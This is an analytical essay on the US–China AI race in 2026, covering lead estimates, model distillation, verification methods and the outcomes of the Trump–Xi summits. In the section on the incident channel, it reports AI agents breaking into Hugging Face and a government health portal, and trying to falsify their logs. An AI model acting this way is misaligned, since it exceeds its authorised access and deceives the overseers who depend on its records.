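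Chinese officials who expect manufacturing to decide the AI contest may believe that China already leads, and they can cite its robots as evidence. If so, both governments think they are ahead.

### What neither side can see

Public tests leave out models that developers have not released. ChinaTalk says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average lag of seven months, but the addition is its author's personal estimate. Chinese officials mostly see the models that American companies release, so they may underestimate the American lead. Washington cannot be sure that every Chinese developer is as open as the well-known ones.

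Nobody outside China knows exactly how much computing power its developers have, either. They can rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some chips into China. If Chinese developers had twice the computing power that IFP assumes, the American advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and IFP's estimates imply that the lead it provides would shrink by only about three months.

The greatest uncertainty is how much Chinese developers' progress depends on American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month lead that American computing power should produce, leaving a gap of about six and a half months, close to what Epoch observes. This match is weak support for the estimate, because IFP had little direct evidence, mainly some experiments that DeepSeek ran with r1. Clever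 engineering in China could also explain some of the difference. ChinaTalk doubts that it does, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

Two governments that accept the same test scores can reach opposite conclusions about whether China can take the lead, depending on how much of its progress they attribute to copying American models. If copying explains why China is so close, Chinese models cannot easily overtake, because they have fewer better answers to copy as they catch up. They would also slow down if American developers did, as in Gan's example, where most of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries. ChinaTalk imagines American companies holding each new model back for an extra six months. If copying saves Chinese developers about six months, they would have to wait about six months longer for something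 to copy, and the gap might hardly change. But if China's progress is mostly its own work, it would continue during an American pause, and China could take the lead. American officials who believe China relies on copying and Chinese officials who believe its progress is mostly its own would both be confident about the race.

Events may soon test the two stories. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut what copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find workarounds. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect a model's programming ability, because customers can still see the code the model writes and each action it takes. If the measures work and copying matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If they keep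 pace, Americans will have to decide whether the copying continued in secret or mattered less than they thought.

### Ways to check, and ways to cheat

Each government could try to reduce its uncertainty in several ways, and its rival could try to mislead it in each.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | How a state could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Skill at the chosen tasks | Unreleased models | Train for public tests, or hold back the best model |
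| A shared set of secret tests | Skill at tasks that both sides accept | Any model a state does not submit | Leak the questions, or submit a weaker model |
| Counting chips and data centres | Ability to build the next model | How well developers use the chips | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Intelligence | Unreleased models and plans | Whatever spies cannot reach | Plant false information |

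Testing released models is inexpensive and needs nobody's consent, but it works better for the United States than for China. CAISI could run V4 Pro on cloud-based chips without going through DeepSeek. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the best American models because the companies don't release them for download. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access from China. Chinese testers can use resellers, but then they depend on a service the American developer can monitor, change or cut off.

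A shared set of tests would give both governments the same scores. The questions would have to be new to the developers, but whoever wrote them would know the answers. Each country could therefore write half the questions, and a model that did far better on its own country's half would arouse suspicion. This would expose a state that was exaggerating its models' abilities, but not one that submitted a weaker model to look harmless. The two governments have agreed to exchange testing practices, but that alone would not produce shared scores.

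Chip counts are a better guide to the future than to the present. A rival can photograph a large data centre from above, but the photograph does not show which chips are inside or who is renting them, just as satellite photographs in 1972 showed launchers but not warheads. A rough count would still be useful. If each doubling of computing power adds only about three months of progress, an inspector whose count was wrong by a factor of two would misjudge the lead by about three months, which is less than the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far DeepSeek lags.

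Intelligence gathering is the only method that might reach unreleased models without the developer's help. But agencies can interpret evidence to suit themselves, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles. Even accurate intelligence does little for a negotiation. If American spies learned that a Chinese laboratory was a year behind, the United States could not show Beijing the evidence without exposing its source. Chinese negotiators would not know how much the Americans knew, so the two sides would still lack an accurate mutual appraisal. Outside experts who tested unreleased models inside both countries' companies could provide one, but they would also see the secrets that each government most wants to protect.

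## What the United States and China agreed in 2026, and how far beliefs explain it

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in May, September and November. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" without describing them. They did not agree to slow or limit AI development. They also did not agree to let outside experts test both countries' unreleased models, or to anything else that would show both governments which country leads.

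### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, advised him to use the meeting to check China's compliance and avoid any outcome that would reduce American leverage. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials said the two countries had also agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but little had come of it by September, according to Boston 25 News.

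Trump did not expect much more from the Washington summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September he said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs. Trump may have meant only that neither country wanted binding limits. If he thought Xi wanted no safeguards, he held a mistaken second-order belief.

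The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version, which matches the American one in substance. The ministry still called the technology AI, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call it SI. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

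In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also hoped to discuss how to keep human judgment in command.

On 16 November, three days before the next summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips that Chinese companies can rent in other countries' data centres. Anthropic had called for this change in its May paper because American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

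Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. The next day Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few.

If the new restrictions halved the computing power available to Chinese developers, the American lead would grow by about three months, according to the IFP estimates described earlier. Washington was therefore trying to widen its lead in the same week that it discussed safeguards with Beijing. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, similarly says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage.

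### The "minimum guardrails"

Some news reports overstated the evidence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) announced an agreement in its headline, but the remarks it quotes from Trump's NBC interview are weaker. Trump said both leaders thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

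China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use the word "guardrails". It reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

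On 20 November Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), a fact sheet from the same day, puts the economic results first. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported Trump's remarks about safeguards without disputing them.

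The two leaders therefore probably discussed safeguards in general terms, and neither objected to the idea. There is no good evidence that they agreed on a particular rule for developing AI.

In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with this but much vaguer, and does not mention the military. Bessent also says that the promise had nothing to do with competition and that American developers still needed to keep their lead.

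### What the incident channel would have to do

An American AI agent, a system that carries out tasks online with little supervision, could accidentally break into a Chinese power company's computers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how Washington would then assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. This has become a practical worry since July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

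Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed from one country to the other, but it might not meet Chan's.

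Triolo thinks both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might learn about an accident from the country that suffered it. Both governments would also need technical staff to run the channel.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments would have trouble telling them apart over a channel, because one that had ordered an attack would also call to say it was an accident. Its rival would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did. A leading state could lose more by sharing those records than by apologizing, because they could reveal how capable an unreleased model was. The records might also be unreliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs.

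### Cheap agreements and expensive ones

The table sets the results beside the kinds of agreement described earlier, starting with the one that costs the leader least.

| Kind of agreement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Both governments announced one in September but did not define an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent said in November that he expected one |
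| Shared safety rules | Trump promised "joint guardrails" without details, and Bessent reported a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations |
| Verified slowdown or limit | None |

The promise about military operations is a shared rule, but both countries probably give up less under it than they would under rules on testing. It restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves developers free to build the most capable models they can. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance, and a violation might go unnoticed until a war had started.

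The two governments agreed only to measures that required small concessions. The bargaining argument predicts this, but so does almost any theory of the rivalry, since governments usually find it easier to set up a telephone line than to give up a weapon. The outcome therefore doesn't show that beliefs about the lead were responsible.

### Why they agreed on this much and no more

In The Straits Times, Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks. A president who is sure his country is ahead can more easily dismiss the charge that talking shows weakness. Confidence may therefore make a small commitment like a hotline easier to agree on, even though it makes a limit on development harder. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

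Trump's confidence in the American lead does not explain why he began to promise guardrails. In September he said the United States was leading everyone, and he expected no guardrails from the summit. On 20 November he again said the United States was first and China second, but this time he announced guardrails. Either something else had changed, or the announcement meant very little.

Others explain the talks differently. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as acknowledging that the two countries are serious competitors, which suggests that China's closeness to the United States in AI mattered more than the American lead. Bessent's own reason, in an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie, was that the two countries should communicate closely because they are the top two AI powers "by a lot." That argument would hold whichever of them was ahead, because it depends on their lead over everyone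 else.

Accidents are a better explanation for the change in Trump's position. KJZZ reports that growing technology outages at home led him to replace the White House's cyber director. When he announced the guardrails, he said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". The bargaining formula implies that a leader who comes to fear disaster more can become readier to deal, even if he is as sure of winning as before. Officials in Beijing were worried too, partly because an American security firm had recently found flaws in WeChat, China's main messaging app. But the Hugging Face attack cannot have started the talks, because Chinese officials had already announced the AI dialogue in May, before the attack. The attack can more easily explain why the talks' first concrete result was a channel for incidents.

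Trade helps explain why China remained friendly just after Washington tightened the chip limits. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further export controls. His cabinet is divided, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling China American chips while Bessent has been more hawkish. The two countries are also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side. These interests gave Xi a reason to keep Trump happy, but they don't explain why the two leaders agreed to anything on AI. Xi could have pleased Trump by buying more American farm produce instead.

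The two presidents also get on well. Xi broke with nearly fifty years of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, and Trump told him they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. Their friendship may have made announcements easier, but it did not prevent the chip restrictions. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubts that summits will change America's choice to compete with China.

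Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, offers an explanation for why the talks did not produce more. He argues that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA reports that he thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. His argument fits the earlier bargaining analysis, because a follower that expects to catch up can hope for better terms later.

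Jonathan Czin of Brookings describes a "deeply ingrained suspicion" in China that any talks about restraint are a trap to slow it down. He also says that Americans have not agreed on what to do about AI, so American negotiators may have had no limit to propose. China is reluctant to join nuclear arms talks for a related reason. One expert in Global Times calls talks with the United States and Russia "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller, an objection that trailing states often raise against a freeze.

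These explanations are compatible with one another, and several of them could be true at once. They do make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| American confidence (Chan) | Trump cools on talks if he doubts the lead | Talks go further after a Chinese model takes first place |
| Chinese hope of catching up (McGuire) | China avoids limits while it expects the gap to close | China accepts a limit while its models are gaining |
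| Fear of a trap (Czin) | China avoids limits that seem designed to slow it | China accepts a limit without any sign that the United States will bear its share |
| Incidents with AI agents | Talks speed up after accidents | A serious accident changes nothing |
| Trade | AI talks succeed or fail with the trade truce | The incident channel survives a trade war |
| Friendship between the leaders | Cooperation fades when either leaves office | Officials keep the channel running under a new president |

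McGuire's and Czin's explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that China will refuse a limit today. Their predictions would differ if the new chip restrictions worked and Chinese models fell further behind. China should then become more willing to accept a limit if it has been refusing because it hopes to catch up, but it may become less willing if it has been refusing because it fears a trap, since the restrictions would have confirmed its suspicion.

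China's response would also depend on its motive if the United States put binding safety rules on its own companies first, which a Chinese state-linked account has demanded as a condition for serious talks. The rules would give China some reason to be reassured if it mainly feared a trap, but if it mainly hoped to catch up, it might welcome the American delay and carry on with its own development.

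None of this evidence exists yet. Both governments had said their AI dialogue would meet in November, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a session. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Before then, Trump will probably meet Xi again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to enikos.gr's *G20*, a Greek report from 4 December that cites the Associated Press.

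For now, beliefs about who leads in AI explain little about what the two governments agreed to. These beliefs may explain more about why the governments set no limit, but neither leader is known to have proposed one, so nobody can say which belief would have led the other to refuse. Trump's dislike of regulation might have been enough to rule out a limit, whatever he thought about China.

### The case for a secure American lead

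If McGuire is right that China's hope of catching up hinders cooperation, the United States might make cooperation more likely by ending that hope. Anthropic made an argument of this kind on 14 May, the day the Beijing summit began. It wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, compared with the three to eight months that most measurements suggest today. To widen the lead, it proposes stopping Chinese developers from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models.

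Anthropic expects a lead of that size to give the United States leverage to reward Beijing for cooperating on AI governance and other matters. It also expects the lead to relieve pressure on companies, which may skip safety tests if a rival is close behind. Anthropic also says Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that Chinese developers would be more careful if they were further behind, and participants in the race experiment described earlier took more risks when they had fallen behind.

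Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September essay that he wanted to slow Chinese progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions, but that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". He later told CBS that the long-term aim would be for the two countries to jointly set a speed limit on AI progress, which he thought would be very difficult.

China's foreign ministry condemned the essay rather than treating it as an offer, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to Boston 25 News. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should cooperate with a plan whose first step is to hold it back. These statements may also be partly tactical, since China gains if they persuade Washington to relax the chip limits. But they are still what one would expect if Czin is right about Chinese suspicion.

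Under the bargaining formula, a bigger lead that both governments recognise gets the United States better terms without creating more room for a deal. If the danger is 20 percent and the United States' chance of winning rises from 70 to 90 percent, its possible share of the prize rises from 56–76 percent to 72–92 percent, but the range stays 20 points wide.

A bigger lead could widen the bargaining range if it ended a disagreement about who would win. In the earlier example, one government put its chance of winning at 70 percent and the other put its own at 45, which left only 8 points of the prize to bargain over. If a bigger lead convinced both that the odds were 90 to 10, there would be 20 points. This is the best version of the argument for a secure lead, and it resembles Blainey's view that peace lasts longer when nobody doubts who is stronger.

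But the argument depends on China accepting that it has lost. If American officials raised their estimate to 95 percent while Chinese officials lowered theirs only to 35, no deal would be possible. Chinese officials who count on China's factories or chip industry could stay hopeful. Trump said in November that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

The leader would also have to offer something in return. China wants chips, but the planned lead depends on withholding them. Washington could instead offer lower tariffs or access to finished AI services. It might offer nothing, though, because a leader that is far enough ahead has little reason to make concessions to end the race, as in Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing.

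An even race avoids some of these problems. Neither side would have to accept second place, and if both feared losing, both could prefer an equal deal to the risk of racing on. But the United States would first have to let China catch up, which no American government is likely to do on purpose. If the two countries then failed to agree, they would be in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in several models. These advantages therefore support offering a deal if the two countries draw level, but they are a poor reason for the United States to give up its lead.

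Timing is a problem for the secure-lead strategy too. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, the same year it hopes the United States will have a commanding lead. If the two governments wait until then for serious talks, the systems they most want to control will already exist, and Beijing will have faced two years of restrictions it regards as hostile.

A long lead would still be useful if those talks failed. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, so American developers could spend some of that time on safety without losing first place. They would not need China's consent, though they would have to resist using the time to get further ahead. The chance to do this safety work is a better argument for a lead than the hope that a lead would make China easier to deal with.
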